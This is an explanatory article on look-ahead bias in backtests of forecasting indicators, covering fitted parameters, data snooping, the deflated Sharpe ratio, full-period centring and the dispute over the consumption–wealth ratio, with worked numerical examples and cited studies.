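# Look-ahead bias in backtests of predictive indicators

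## Indicators, learning periods and kinds of test

Look-ahead bias is the error in a measured forecasting record that comes from using information nobody had at the date of the forecast. It arises mostly in backtests, which apply a forecasting rule to past events whose outcomes the tester already knows. Backtests are popular because recessions, large earthquakes and banking crises come years apart, so testing a warning sign on future events could take decades. But the events in a backtest are often the same ones that suggested the warning sign or that people used to choose its settings.

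In an invented example of look-ahead bias, an analyst has forty years of figures on the growth of bank lending in one country. The country had banking crises in years 10, 19, 28 and 37, and in the year before each crisis lending had grown by 7.1, 8.4, 6.3 and 9.0 percent respectively. The analyst uses the whole record to set an alarm threshold of 6.3 percent, then reports that the indicator warned of all four crises a year ahead, with false alarms in only five of the other 36 years.

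The indicator was certain to catch all four crises because the threshold was set at the lowest reading that preceded any of them. Any series of numbers, even lottery draws, would catch every crisis under that procedure. The number of false alarms is somewhat informative, since lottery draws would produce about 29 on average. But the analyst can lower that number too, by trying other lending series or a warning two years ahead instead of one.

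Now suppose the analyst had followed the same procedure in real time, always setting the threshold at the lowest reading before any earlier crisis. There is no threshold before the crisis of year 10, because there is no earlier crisis to take it from. The threshold is then 7.1, which catches the crisis of year 19 but misses the one of year 28. After that miss it drops to 6.3, which catches the crisis of year 37, so the procedure catches two of the three crises for which it has a threshold. If crises keep arising in the same way, which is a generous assumption, there is a one-in-five chance that the reading before a fifth crisis will be the lowest of the five and fall below the threshold.

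An indicator is a quantity computed from data and used to forecast a later outcome. The learning period is the stretch of past data used to define, tune or select the indicator, and the test period is the stretch used to score its forecasts. A score is in-sample if it comes from the data used to fix the indicator, and out-of-sample if it comes from data that played no part in fixing it. In the invented case, all forty years served as both learning period and test period, so the whole score was in-sample.

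*The EEPAS Model Revisited* (2025) describes software for an earthquake model that treats every earthquake as a possible precursor of larger ones. Users calibrate the parameters once, on the learning period, and hold them fixed throughout the test period. Newly observed earthquakes still enter the forecasts as they occur, which is legitimate because a real forecaster would have seen them too.

It is easy to mistake in-sample data for out-of-sample data. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) points out that choosing among models by their performance on a dataset compromises that dataset for testing, much as training on it would, and recommends heavily discounting scores from a training sample. It adds that testing an AI weather model in a new country is not a fresh test if the model was trained on global data, because those data already covered that country.

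### What a forecast may depend on

Write *I(t)* for everything available at time *t*. A forecast issued at *t* about the outcome at *t + h* has the form

*F = g(x, θ)*

where *x* is the latest readings, *θ* is the settings, and *g* is the formula that combines them. The information rule is that all of these, *x*, *θ* and *g* itself, may depend only on *I(t)*. Most people who run backtests take care over *x*. The settings are easier to get wrong, because they include every coefficient and threshold, the averages used for scaling, and the decision to look at bank lending rather than house prices. The data values count as well: the reading for year 14 has to be the figure as it stood in year 14.

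Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, states the rule by comparing two data histories. If they agree on everything available by *t*, the forecast made at *t* must be the same in both, however they differ afterwards. The invented indicator fails this test. Lending growth of 6.8 percent in year 14 counts as an alarm under the threshold of 6.3. But if the year 27 reading were 7.5 instead of 6.3, the threshold would rise to 7.1 and the year 14 alarm would disappear, so the forecast depends on data from thirteen years later.

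The date a figure became available matters here, and Fonseca distinguishes it from the date the figure describes. A forecaster in April does not know a statistic about March that the statistics office publishes in May. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann, 2008) describes the standard mistake in finance as assuming that a company's earnings are public the moment the accounting period ends.

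The order of operations matters too. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), on predicting outcomes from online course activity logs, requires the analyst to discard everything after the cutoff date before averaging or transforming the data. If an analyst subtracts a forty-year mean from each reading and only then discards the later years, those years still affect the remaining readings through the mean. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for machine-learning-based science, lists the same mistake, scaling the training and test data together. It also warns against splitting a time series at random, because the training data then include observations from after the test observations.

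The threshold error also occurs in real research. Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti (2026), in *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis*, found that many reported trading signals for corporate bonds worked only when researchers capped or removed extreme returns after the fact, using cutoffs computed from the full sample. Their remedy is to compute each cutoff from what an investor could have known when buying the bonds.

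One way to test for leaks is to alter the later data, rerun the backtest and see whether any earlier forecast changes. This finds some leaks, but a clean result is weak evidence that there are none. When Fonseca planted 33 leaks in a set of test programs, a check of this kind missed 18. Fonseca also proves that no method can certify every possible program if the date at which one figure becomes available may depend on the value of another. In most real backtests, a fixed schedule determines those dates, so an automatic check can guarantee that the program is free of leaks, provided the dates it is given are right.

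### Four routes for later information

**Fitted parameters** are the source of look-ahead bias in the invented case. They include any number that a procedure estimates from data, even if it hardly looks like a parameter. The output gap, for instance, is the distance between an economy's output and its trend, and the estimated trend near the end of a series shifts as later years are added. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that later revisions to the estimated gap were about as large as the gap itself. Most of the problem came from re-estimating the trend, and revisions to the published output figures mattered less.

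**Choice or redefinition of the indicator.** An analyst can refit every coefficient on past data alone and still use a variable that nobody would have picked at the time. Lehigh University's *Are Machine Learning Investment Returns Overstated?* quotes the researcher Yan on backtests of machine-learning strategies that start in the 1960s, which give investors of that decade knowledge of useful variables that academics identified only in the 1990s and 2000s. Redefining an indicator introduces the same bias less visibly. If an indicator misses a crisis and its designer then switches to a broader measure of credit that would have caught it, that crisis is no longer a test of the new measure. Changing the definition of a crisis creates the same problem. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* says there may be good reasons to change the definition of a weather event, and asks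 forecasters to disclose and explain the change.

Statistics offices often revise their figures for years after first publishing them. A backtest that downloads today's series for 1990 uses numbers that no forecaster had in 1990. Backtests can avoid this by using data vintages, which are datasets exactly as they stood on a given publication date. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, notes that researchers comparing models rarely do this. Using vintages matters a great deal for most macroeconomic series but makes no difference for market prices, which nobody revises.

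**The designer's own knowledge.** Anyone who designs a crisis indicator today knows that 2008 happened and roughly why. That knowledge affects which mechanisms seem worth modelling, how long a warning seems reasonable and which episodes look like exceptions, but none of this influence appears in the code. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023) calls backtesting flawed "by design" because the researcher has lived through the test period and has some idea of what moved prices. Researchers can report which indicators they searched through, but they have no similar record of how their memory influenced the design, and it seems hard to remove that influence afterwards. Language models have an equivalent problem, because a model asked to "forecast" an old event may have read about the outcome in training.

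### Kinds of test, from weakest to strongest

Tests of indicators differ in how many of these sources of look-ahead bias they remove. A simulated out-of-sample test refits the rule at each past date, using only earlier observations. A prediction test fixes the rule, the forecast and the scoring method before the outcome occurs.

| Test | Fitted parameters | Choice of indicator | Revised data | Designer's knowledge |
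|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample fit | open | open | open | open |
| Simulated out-of-sample test | closed | open, unless the tester repeats the choice at each date | open | open |
| The same, with original data vintages | closed | open, unless the tester repeats the choice at each date | closed | open |
| Prediction test | closed | closed | closed | closed |

Seismologists have their own names for most of this. In a review of earthquake forecasting, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) call any test on past data retrospective, and pseudo-prospective if the model saw only data from before some date and the forecasts cover the time after it. They reserve "prospective" for tests on data that do not exist yet. A pseudo-prospective test is formally out-of-sample, they write, but the modellers may still have let the test data influence their choices, consciously or not. As a rule of thumb, they treat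 a retrospective score as an upper bound on the prospective one. *Earthquake forecasting* (2013), a theoretical paper on earthquake precursors, similarly treats scores on past earthquake catalogues as good for a preliminary selection of precursors and the prospective score as the final criterion.

A prediction test can be run after the event, because its validity depends on when people could last change the setup. Mizrahi and colleagues accept a forecast that a computer produces later, as long as the model has no access to anything past the forecast date and the testers specified the test data in advance.

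Diebold argues that splitting the past into a learning period and a test period mostly wastes data when the goal is to choose between models. In his view, statistical criteria that use the full sample and penalize each extra parameter work better, and a split adds another choice to tune, its date. This seems right for fitted parameters. But a penalty for extra parameters doesn't correct for output figures that the statistics office has since revised, or for a researcher's memory of the crisis. Diebold still sees a role for simulated tests in showing how models would have done in particular episodes, and he insists on vintage data for that purpose.

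The ranking also covers only look-ahead bias. A prediction test with a single event rules out every route to that bias but may still tell us very little, because one hit could be luck. Mizrahi and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how long an earthquake model must be tested before its score stabilizes. Most published evaluations in their field are retrospective because prospective tests require this wait.

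### Overfitting, data snooping and survivorship bias

Overfitting means that a rule has adapted to chance patterns in its learning period. It can happen without look-ahead bias. An analyst who fits twenty coefficients to twenty-five past observations and forecasts the next one will probably forecast badly, but the error will appear in the backtest results. Conversely, a backtest with one wrongly dated series has look-ahead bias even if nobody fitted anything. Both problems occur when someone scores an overfitted rule on its own learning period, because the chance patterns then count as successes.

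Data snooping means trying many indicators or settings on the same data and reporting the best. *The Seven Sins of Quantitative Investing*, a textbook chapter on backtesting errors, repeats an example of a strategy with an excellent backtest that buys stocks whose ticker symbol has S as its third letter and bets against those with U. Even if every trade in such a backtest uses only information available on its date, the selection introduces look-ahead bias because whoever picked S and U had seen the results. The chapter also says that test data become training data when a team checks its strategy against them, adjusts it and checks again.

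Authors disagree on whether data snooping is a form of look-ahead bias. Daniel and colleagues treat it as separate from the bias they study, while *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* counts repeated tuning on a backtest as look-ahead. If the information rule covers the choice of indicator, as it should, snooping on the test period breaks it. Snooping only on the learning period doesn't break the rule, and a clean test afterwards will expose a spurious result.

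Survivorship bias comes from keeping only the cases that lasted. A database of investment funds that drops the failed ones makes the average fund look too good, whether or not anyone is forecasting. It becomes look-ahead bias when a backtest picks from the list of survivors, because nobody knew at the start which funds would be on it. Daniel and colleagues simulated buying equal amounts of the 500 stocks in the S&P 500 and holding them from the start of 2001 to the end of 2006. The return was 6.4 percent a year with the index members of 2006 and 2.3 percent with those of 2001. They add that including failed funds in the database does not fully solve the problem, since many studies rank funds in one period and then evaluate only those that still exist at the end of the next.

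Machine-learning researchers use a broader term, leakage, which *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines as introducing information about the target that should not legitimately be available. Leakage includes look-ahead bias, but also cases where timing is not the obvious problem. For example, *REFORMS* cites a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it.

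## Why a fitted indicator scores well on its own learning data

A useless indicator can score well on its learning data because the analyst fitted its coefficients to the outcomes, picked it as the best of many candidates, or measured each reading against an average that includes later data. Simple models show how large each error can be. They also show that correcting for the number of candidates, the best-known remedy, does not remove the error caused by including later data in the average.

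### Fitting the coefficients

Suppose economic growth is a weighted sum of six variables plus noise with variance *s²*. To predict growth, a forecaster estimates the weights from 60 quarters of learning data by least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors on that data. Anyone who knew the true weights would have a mean squared error of *s²*, because nobody can forecast the noise.

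Over 60 quarters the squared noise adds up to 60*s²* on average. Six adjustable coefficients let the fit match whatever part of the noise happens to line up with the six variables, which is 6*s²* on average. That leaves 54*s²*, or 0.9*s²* per quarter. Now imagine replaying the same 60 quarters with the same readings but fresh noise. The fresh noise contributes 60*s²*, and the forecasts are also wrong by the old noise that the coefficients absorbed, which adds 6*s²*. The error is now 1.1*s²* per quarter. For *p* coefficients and *n* observations, the two results are

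*error on the learning data = s²(1 − p/n)*

*error on new outcomes = s²(1 + p/n)*

If the six variables are unrelated to growth, a forecaster who ignores them has an error of *s²*. Using them to forecast raises that error by 10 percent, although the in-sample score suggests a 10 percent reduction.

Statisticians call the gap between the two errors, 2*s²p/n*, the optimism of the fit. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give a more general expression for it:

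*optimism = (2/n) × the sum over all observations of Cov(outcome, its own forecast)*

Fitting an indicator pulls each forecast in the learning data towards the outcome it is scored against. With six coefficients and 60 observations, raising one quarter's growth by a point raises the fitted value for that quarter by 0.1 points on average. A forecast made in real time could not have responded to that quarter's noise, so the resulting improvement in the score is entirely look-ahead bias.

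Real forecasts also use new values of the variables, which makes them somewhat less accurate. If the variables are normally distributed and the linear model is correct, Rosset and Tibshirani's result simplifies to an error of *s²*(1 + *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1)). The table gives all three errors as multiples of *s²*. The last row shows the earlier case of twenty coefficients fitted to twenty-five observations.

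| Observations | Coefficients | Learning data | New outcomes, same readings | New outcomes, new readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.03 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 6.00 |

These figures assume that the noise is independent between quarters and constant in size, and that the relationship stays the same. If the true relationship is not linear, the first two errors rise by the same amount and the gap between them stays at 2*s²p/n*, but the error at new readings can rise further. The figures also assume that the forecaster chose the six variables without looking at the outcomes. Someone who keeps the best six of fifty fits more noise than someone who chose six in advance, so using *p* = 6 in the formula understates the optimism.

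Counting coefficients also stops working for very large models. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) discusses models that fit every learning outcome exactly and still forecast well on new readings. Such models have zero error on the learning data whether they forecast well or badly, so the in-sample score is no guide to how well they forecast.

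### Choosing the best of many

Choosing the best of several indicators inflates its score even if nobody fits a coefficient. Suppose a researcher tests 100 useless indicators and gives each a z-score, which is its performance divided by the standard error that chance alone would produce. Each z-score is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single useless indicator has a 2.3 percent chance of scoring above 2, but the best of 100 has a 90 percent chance.

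Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, approximate the expected score of the best of *N* independent trials as

*E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))*

Here *γ* is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and *Z⁻¹*(*q*) is the score that a normal draw falls below with probability *q*. For *N* = 100, the two scores are 2.33 and 2.68, and their weighted average is 2.53. For *N* = 1,000, the formula gives 3.26. The exact values are slightly lower, 2.51 and 3.24. The best of ten trials averages about 1.5, so a hundred times as many trials roughly doubles the score. As Bailey and colleagues point out, a strategy with only seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions, and the best of them would average above 2.6.

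The usual score in finance is the Sharpe ratio, an investment's average annual return above the safe interest rate divided by the volatility of that return. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the ratio measured over *y* years has a standard deviation of 1/√*y*. For a five-year backtest that is 0.45, so the highest measured ratio among 100 useless strategies is expected to be about 2.5 × 0.45, or 1.1. Among 1,000, it is expected to be about 1.45. For comparison, Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, measured 0.98 for holding a fund that tracks the S&P 500 from 2017 to 2021, which were good years for American shares.

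None of this performance carries over to later data. Bailey and colleagues simulated sets of random walks with no trend. From each set, they picked the walk with the highest Sharpe ratio in the first half of the period, then measured its ratio in the second half. The selected walks' ratios centred on 1.7 in the first half and zero in the second.

From the same formula they derive a minimum backtest length, which is the number of years at which the best of *N* useless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio no higher than a chosen target:

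*minimum years ≈ (E[max] / target)²*

With a target of 1, two years of data allow about 7 trials and five years allow 45. A search over 100 strategies needs 6.4 years of data, and one over 1,000 needs 10.6. Halving the target to 0.5 quadruples the data needed for the same number of trials.

A backtest of the minimum length is still weak evidence. Under the assumptions of Bailey and colleagues, someone who tries 45 strategies on five years of data has a 44 percent chance of finding a Sharpe ratio of 1, and the chance reaches 95 percent only at about 235 trials. Their claim that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find one is therefore too strong. But a 44 percent chance of being fooled is high for a backtest that meets the requirement, and they call the minimum length necessary rather than sufficient.

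### Correlated and unrecorded trials

The formula assumes independent trials, which real searches rarely produce. A rule that buys after a 50-day rise and one that buys after a 51-day rise make nearly the same trades, so trying both is barely more likely to produce a high score by luck than trying one. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (Pav, 2019) uses Slepian's lemma, which implies that the maximum of a set of normal scores tends to fall as the correlations between them rise.

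If every pair of trials has the same correlation *ρ*, each score is the sum of a part common to all trials and a part specific to that trial. The common part raises or lowers all scores equally, so only the specific parts affect how far the best score exceeds the others. This multiplies the expected maximum by √(1 − *ρ*). For 100 trials with a correlation of 0.5, the expected maximum falls from 2.5 to 1.8, about what 16 independent trials would give. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.8, which is less than three independent trials would give.

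Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. If the versions had been independent, the expected maximum would have been about 1.9. The search therefore produced the maximum expected from only about 100 independent trials over four years, although a single random series gives only a rough estimate.

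Analysts estimate the effective number of independent trials by grouping trials whose returns move together, or by using principal component analysis to find how many separate patterns account for most of the variation. Some tests for data snooping don't need this estimate because they resample the returns of all the candidates together.

Worse, outsiders seldom know how many trials there were. Bailey and colleagues say that researchers almost never report the number, and that nobody can assess the risk of overfitting without it. They compare the practice to an old fraud. An adviser writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month after that, the adviser writes only to those who received the correct forecast, and splits them in half again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts. Each forecast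 was made before its outcome, but the ten recipients don't know that the other 10,230 people received a wrong one.

A separate test period doesn't remove the inflation if its scores influence which strategy is chosen. If an analyst scores ten strategies on it and reports the best, the expected score is again inflated because it is the maximum of ten. *VST* (2026), which describes a system in which AI agents search for trading signals, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios and warns that the breadth of the search inflates this figure.

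### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected maximum into a test. It asks whether the winning strategy beats what the best of *N* useless strategies would be expected to score, instead of whether it beats zero. The threshold is

*SR₀ = √V × E[max]*

where *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

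*DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / D], with D = √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1) × SR²/4)*

In this formula, *SR* is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily data), *T* is the number of returns, and *Φ* converts a z-score into a probability. *D* adjusts for returns that are not normally distributed. It is larger for strategies with occasional large losses (negative skewness) or frequent extreme returns (high kurtosis), because such returns make the measured Sharpe ratio less reliable. Analysts usually want a result of at least 0.95.

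If the best of 100 independent strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily data, the threshold Sharpe ratio is 1.13 and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.79, assuming normal returns. If it had been the only strategy tried, the threshold would be zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio would be above 0.999. With 100 trials, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10 would lower the deflated Sharpe ratio from 0.79 to 0.76. To reach 0.95 with normal returns, a single strategy needs an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.74 and the best of 100 needs 1.87.

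Gencay applied the test to a search in which the language model GPT-4.1 proposed trading strategies one after another and the system recorded every backtest. After 102 trials on data from 2017 to 2021, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, above the threshold of 1.21, but its deflated ratio was 0.86, so it failed the test. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for an equal-weighted holding of the shares.

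That is a single case, and failing the test doesn't prove that a strategy is useless. In five shorter searches of 18 trials each, the winners scored only 0.15 to 0.29 on the test but later earned Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. The equal-weighted holding earned about the same, so these returns are weak evidence of skill, but they don't look like pure luck in the backtest either. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data to show a convincing result, even without a correction for search.

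Short tests make the threshold almost impossible to meet. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 139 test days and 545 recorded trials, which gave a Sharpe ratio threshold of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. None of its strategies came close. Most of the trials measured things other than Sharpe ratios, so counting them all as rival strategies may have made the threshold too high.

The correction therefore still depends on judgment about what to count. *Backtesting* describes an alternative adjustment for multiple tests and says that its users must choose the number of tests, the significance level and the adjustment method, and should check how much the answer depends on those choices. A deflated ratio of 0.95 is also easy to misread as a 95 percent chance that the strategy works, but that chance also depends on how common working strategies are. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López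 de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list this kind of confusion among five common errors.

### Centring on the full-period mean

Many indicators measure how far a series is from its normal level, for example whether house prices or share valuations are unusually high. Computing that level from the whole period is a leak described earlier. It can make a backtest show a profit on coin flips, even without any search or coefficients fitted to the outcomes.

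A price starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 on each of two fair coin flips. A trader bets that the price will return to its mean. Before each flip, the trader buys one unit for every point the price is below the mean, or sells one unit short (a bet on a fall) for every point it is above. The profit on a flip is the number of units held times the change in price.

The full-period mean is the average of all three prices, including the starting price. If both flips are up, the prices are 0, 1 and 2, and the mean is 1. The trader starts one point below the mean, buys one unit and gains 1. The price is then at the mean, so the trader holds nothing during the second flip. If the first flip is up and the second is down, the prices are 0, 1 and 0, and the mean is 1/3. The trader buys a third of a unit and gains 1/3, then sells two thirds of a unit short at a price of 1 and gains 2/3 when the price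 falls. The other two paths are mirror images of these.

| Prices | Full-period mean | Profit on first flip | Profit on second flip | Total | Total using the mean known at each date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, −1, 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, −1, −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |

Each of the four paths earns 1. A trader who uses only the mean known at each date holds nothing before the first flip, because the only price so far equals the mean. After the first flip, the price is half a point from the mean of the two known prices, so the trader bets half a unit on a reversal. That bet wins or loses 1/2 with equal probability, so the average profit is 0.

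The false profit arises because each flip helps to determine the bet on it. If the first flip is up rather than down, it raises two of the three prices and therefore the full-period mean, which makes the trader buy before the rise. In the same way, each outcome in the least-squares fit pulled its own forecast towards itself.

More data doesn't remove the problem. Over *n* flips the rule earns *n*/2 on average, although its bets also get larger as the price moves further from its mean. The rule still makes a profit on about 96 percent of very long paths. If it uses only the mean of the prices known at each date, its average profit is 0 at any length.

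The size of the effect depends on the series. If a series fluctuates around a fixed level, the mean of the first few dozen observations is already close to the full-period mean, so using later data makes little difference. A coin-flip price has no such level, and its full-period mean depends heavily on where the price later went. The danger is greatest for series that drift for years, such as valuations and debt ratios, and a short record may not show whether a series drifts or stays near a fixed level. A related problem affects the consumption–wealth ratio, a well-known predictor of share returns, because its designers estimated its coefficients over the full period.

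When Bailey and colleagues shifted each of their random walks so that all had the same full-period mean, the ones that did best in the first half did worst in the second. This was inevitable because, with the full-period mean fixed, a half above it requires the other half to be below it. A backtest on data centred in this way will therefore show reversals that the original series did not have.

Corrections for multiple trials cannot detect the error. The coin-flip trader tried one rule, so *N* is 1, the expected maximum Sharpe ratio from one useless trial is 0, and the deflated Sharpe ratio subtracts nothing. Writing the rule down in advance doesn't help if the backtest computes the mean from later prices. In a prediction test, the trader could not have placed the bets, because nobody would yet know the mean.

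Gencay demonstrated the same point with a much cruder leak, a planted strategy that used the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the learning period and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00. Its Sharpe ratio was even higher in the test period, at 51.5, because the leak was still there. Ratios that high would make most analysts suspicious, but a profit from centring can look like that of an ordinary good strategy. It too can persist in the test period if the analyst computes the mean over both periods together.

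## Experiments with placebo indicators and with hindsight removed

Researchers can measure look-ahead bias by running the same backtest twice and changing one thing. Some remove a piece of hindsight, for example by re-estimating a coefficient at each date, and see how much of the score remains. Others keep the procedure and replace the indicator with a placebo, a series with no plausible predictive content. If the placebo scores just as well, the indicator's score is not evidence that its content matters. Economists have run both kinds of comparison on the consumption–wealth ratio and still disagree about what the results mean.

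### How the consumption–wealth ratio works

In *Consumption, Aggregate Wealth and Expected Stock Returns* (1999; journal version 2001), Lettau and Ludvigson start from the idea that households consider the future when deciding how much to spend. Households that expect high returns on their wealth can afford to spend more of it now, so high spending relative to wealth should come before high returns.

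The argument rests on a budget constraint. If *c* is the logarithm of consumption and *w* the logarithm of total wealth, then approximately

*c − w = expected sum of ρⁱ × (return on wealth − growth of consumption), i periods ahead*

where *ρ* is a number slightly below 1. If consumption is high relative to wealth, either returns will be high later or consumption will grow slowly. This holds for a wide range of assumptions about what households want. Consumption growth is hard to predict, so most of the variation should come from returns.

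Total wealth includes human capital, the value of everything people will earn in future, and nobody can observe that. Lettau and Ludvigson assume that in the long run it moves with labour income, which leads to the indicator they call cay:

*cay = c − βₐ × a − βᵧ × y*

Here *a* is the logarithm of asset wealth such as shares and houses, and *y* is the logarithm of labour income. All three series are per person and adjusted for inflation. In theory, the weights *βₐ* and *βᵧ* are the average shares of assets and human capital in total wealth. According to CFA Institute's *Consumption, Aggregate Wealth, and Expected Stock Returns (Digest Summary)* (2002), the data require further assumptions, including one about how much people consume of the durable goods they already own.

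Nobody observes the weights either, so Lettau and Ludvigson estimate them by regressing consumption on assets and income over the whole sample. The regression also includes changes in assets and income up to eight quarters before and after each date, a standard correction for the way the three series influence one another. A second regression then predicts the next quarter's share return from cay. Kalotay, Gray and Sin repeated this with data from late 1951 to early 2003 in a 2005 working draft, *Consumer Expectations and Short Horizon Return Predictability*. In their in-sample regression, cay explained 9.4 percent of the variation in quarterly returns, compared with 1.9 percent for the dividend yield, an older indicator.

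The two regressions produce two sets of coefficients, and Lettau and Ludvigson's own out-of-sample test removed look-ahead bias from only one of them. At each date they re-estimated the link between cay and returns using past data, but they kept the weights in cay that they had estimated from the full sample.

Small differences in the weights matter. If asset wealth per person rises by 40 percent and nothing else changes, cay falls by 0.017 more with a weight of 0.35 on assets than with a weight of 0.30. In the regression of Kalotay and colleagues, each 0.01 of cay corresponds to about 2 percentage points of return in the next quarter, so the forecast falls by an extra 3.4 points.

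Estimating the weights on later data can introduce look-ahead bias even though the first regression contains no share returns, because most of the movement in asset wealth comes from share prices. The regression sets the weights to keep consumption, assets and income as close together as possible over the whole period, including the years after each forecast. If share prices are high relative to where they later settle, assets tend to lie above the fitted relationship and cay tends to be low, although nobody could have known at the time where prices would settle. The coin-flip trader who used the full-period mean made a false profit for the same reason.

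### Calendar time in place of consumption

Brennan and Xia (2005), in *tay's as good as cay*, tested this suspicion with a placebo. They ran a similar regression but replaced the logarithm of consumption with calendar time, which rises by the same amount each period. The residual, which they called tay, forecast share returns at least as well as cay did. When they re-estimated the weights each period using only the data available at the time, both indicators lost their out-of-sample forecasting power. They concluded that cay's predictive power came mainly from look-ahead bias.

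Nobody thinks households can learn anything about future returns from the date. But a regression on calendar time measures how far assets and income are from their trend over the whole period, and that trend depends on later data. The coin-flip trader could similarly fit a straight line to all the prices and bet on a return to the line. With the same betting rule as before, the average false profit over a long series is almost half a point per flip, nearly the same as with the full-period mean.

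However, tay is only a partial placebo, because Brennan and Xia replaced consumption but kept cay's other two ingredients, asset wealth and labour income. Their comparison is strong evidence that consumption adds little to the forecast, which matters because the theory is about consumption. It is weaker evidence that the other two series contain nothing useful.

Lettau and Ludvigson replied in the same journal. As the blog post *Lettau Ludvigson vs time trend* (2008) summarizes it, their reply made three points:

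- using the full sample to estimate the weights cannot by itself make the forecasting power spurious
- tay probably has more economic content than Brennan and Xia realized
- in-sample tests are more credible than out-of-sample tests for judging whether a variable predicts returns.

The second point is fair for the reason just given, but it does little to support the role of consumption. The blog itself concludes that an economist whose variable predicts less well than a time trend is "doing it wrong". The third point is part of a wider argument about statistical power, which applies to many indicators besides cay.

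Most of the dispute is about the first point. Four times as much data halves the typical error in an ordinary regression coefficient, but it cuts the error in the weights to about a quarter if consumption, assets and income share a common long-run trend. Lettau and Ludvigson call such estimates "superconsistent". With enough data, they can treat the weights as known.

They also argue, in Kalotay and colleagues' summary, that cay must predict something. If the three series always return to their shared trend, whenever cay is unusually high or low, at least one of them has to move back. Since cay does not forecast consumption or labour income, it has to forecast asset wealth, and the part of asset wealth that moves is the stock market.

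Both arguments depend on a stable shared trend. A regression over fifty years of data is weak evidence of one, because its residuals average zero over the sample and tend to look as if they return to a normal level even when the series have no lasting connection. Later work by the same economists makes the trend look less stable. *Monetary Policy and Asset Valuation* (Bianchi, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2016) uses a version of cay whose mean occasionally jumps between levels. A forecaster using that version has to know the current mean as well as the weights.

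Shifts in an indicator's normal level are easier to see afterwards. In *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence*, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh adjusted price-dividend ratios and similar measures for such shifts. The adjusted ratios had a stable and statistically significant relationship with later returns in-sample, but forecasters would have struggled to exploit it in real time. The main obstacle was estimating the size of each shift, more than its timing.

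Kalotay and colleagues treated the weights as uncertain instead of fixed. They found that the weights were substantially uncertain, but the evidence of predictability remained after they allowed for this. However, an investor with no outside knowledge of the weights did not necessarily get useful signals. The method still estimates the weights and their uncertainty from the full sample, so it doesn't remove the hindsight.

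Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of the test. According to Guo (2003), in *On the Real-Time Forecasting Ability of the Consumption-Wealth Ratio*, Lettau and Ludvigson say that an economist asking whether expected returns vary over time should use the full sample. In the theory, households know the true weights, and the full sample gives the best estimate of what they know. Lettau and Ludvigson accept that an investor, who has to estimate the weights from past data, faces a different problem. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the objection raised by tay, which replaces consumption with the calendar. If a procedure finds equal predictability with tay, its result for cay is poor evidence that households anticipate returns.

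### Using weights known at the time

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, measured how much the hindsight in cay's weights improved its forecasts of returns. They built two versions of cay from annual data for 1945 to 2005, which differed only in how the weights were estimated. One used weights estimated on the full sample, as Lettau and Ludvigson had done. The other re-estimated the weights at each date from the data up to that date. In both, they re-estimated the link between cay and returns at each date.

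They scored the forecasts by out-of-sample R², which compares them with a forecaster who always predicts the average return so far:

*R² = 1 − (mean squared error using cay) / (mean squared error using the average so far)*

They then adjusted it slightly for the number of coefficients. The score is positive if cay gave better forecasts than the average did, and negative if it gave worse ones. The table gives the scores in percent, for forecasts starting in 1965.

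| Forecasts of share returns above the safe interest rate | Weights from the full sample | Weights known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead, all forecasts | 16.78 | −4.33 |
| One year ahead, last 30 years | 7.60 | −12.39 |
| Five years ahead, all forecasts | 30.35 | 9.10 |

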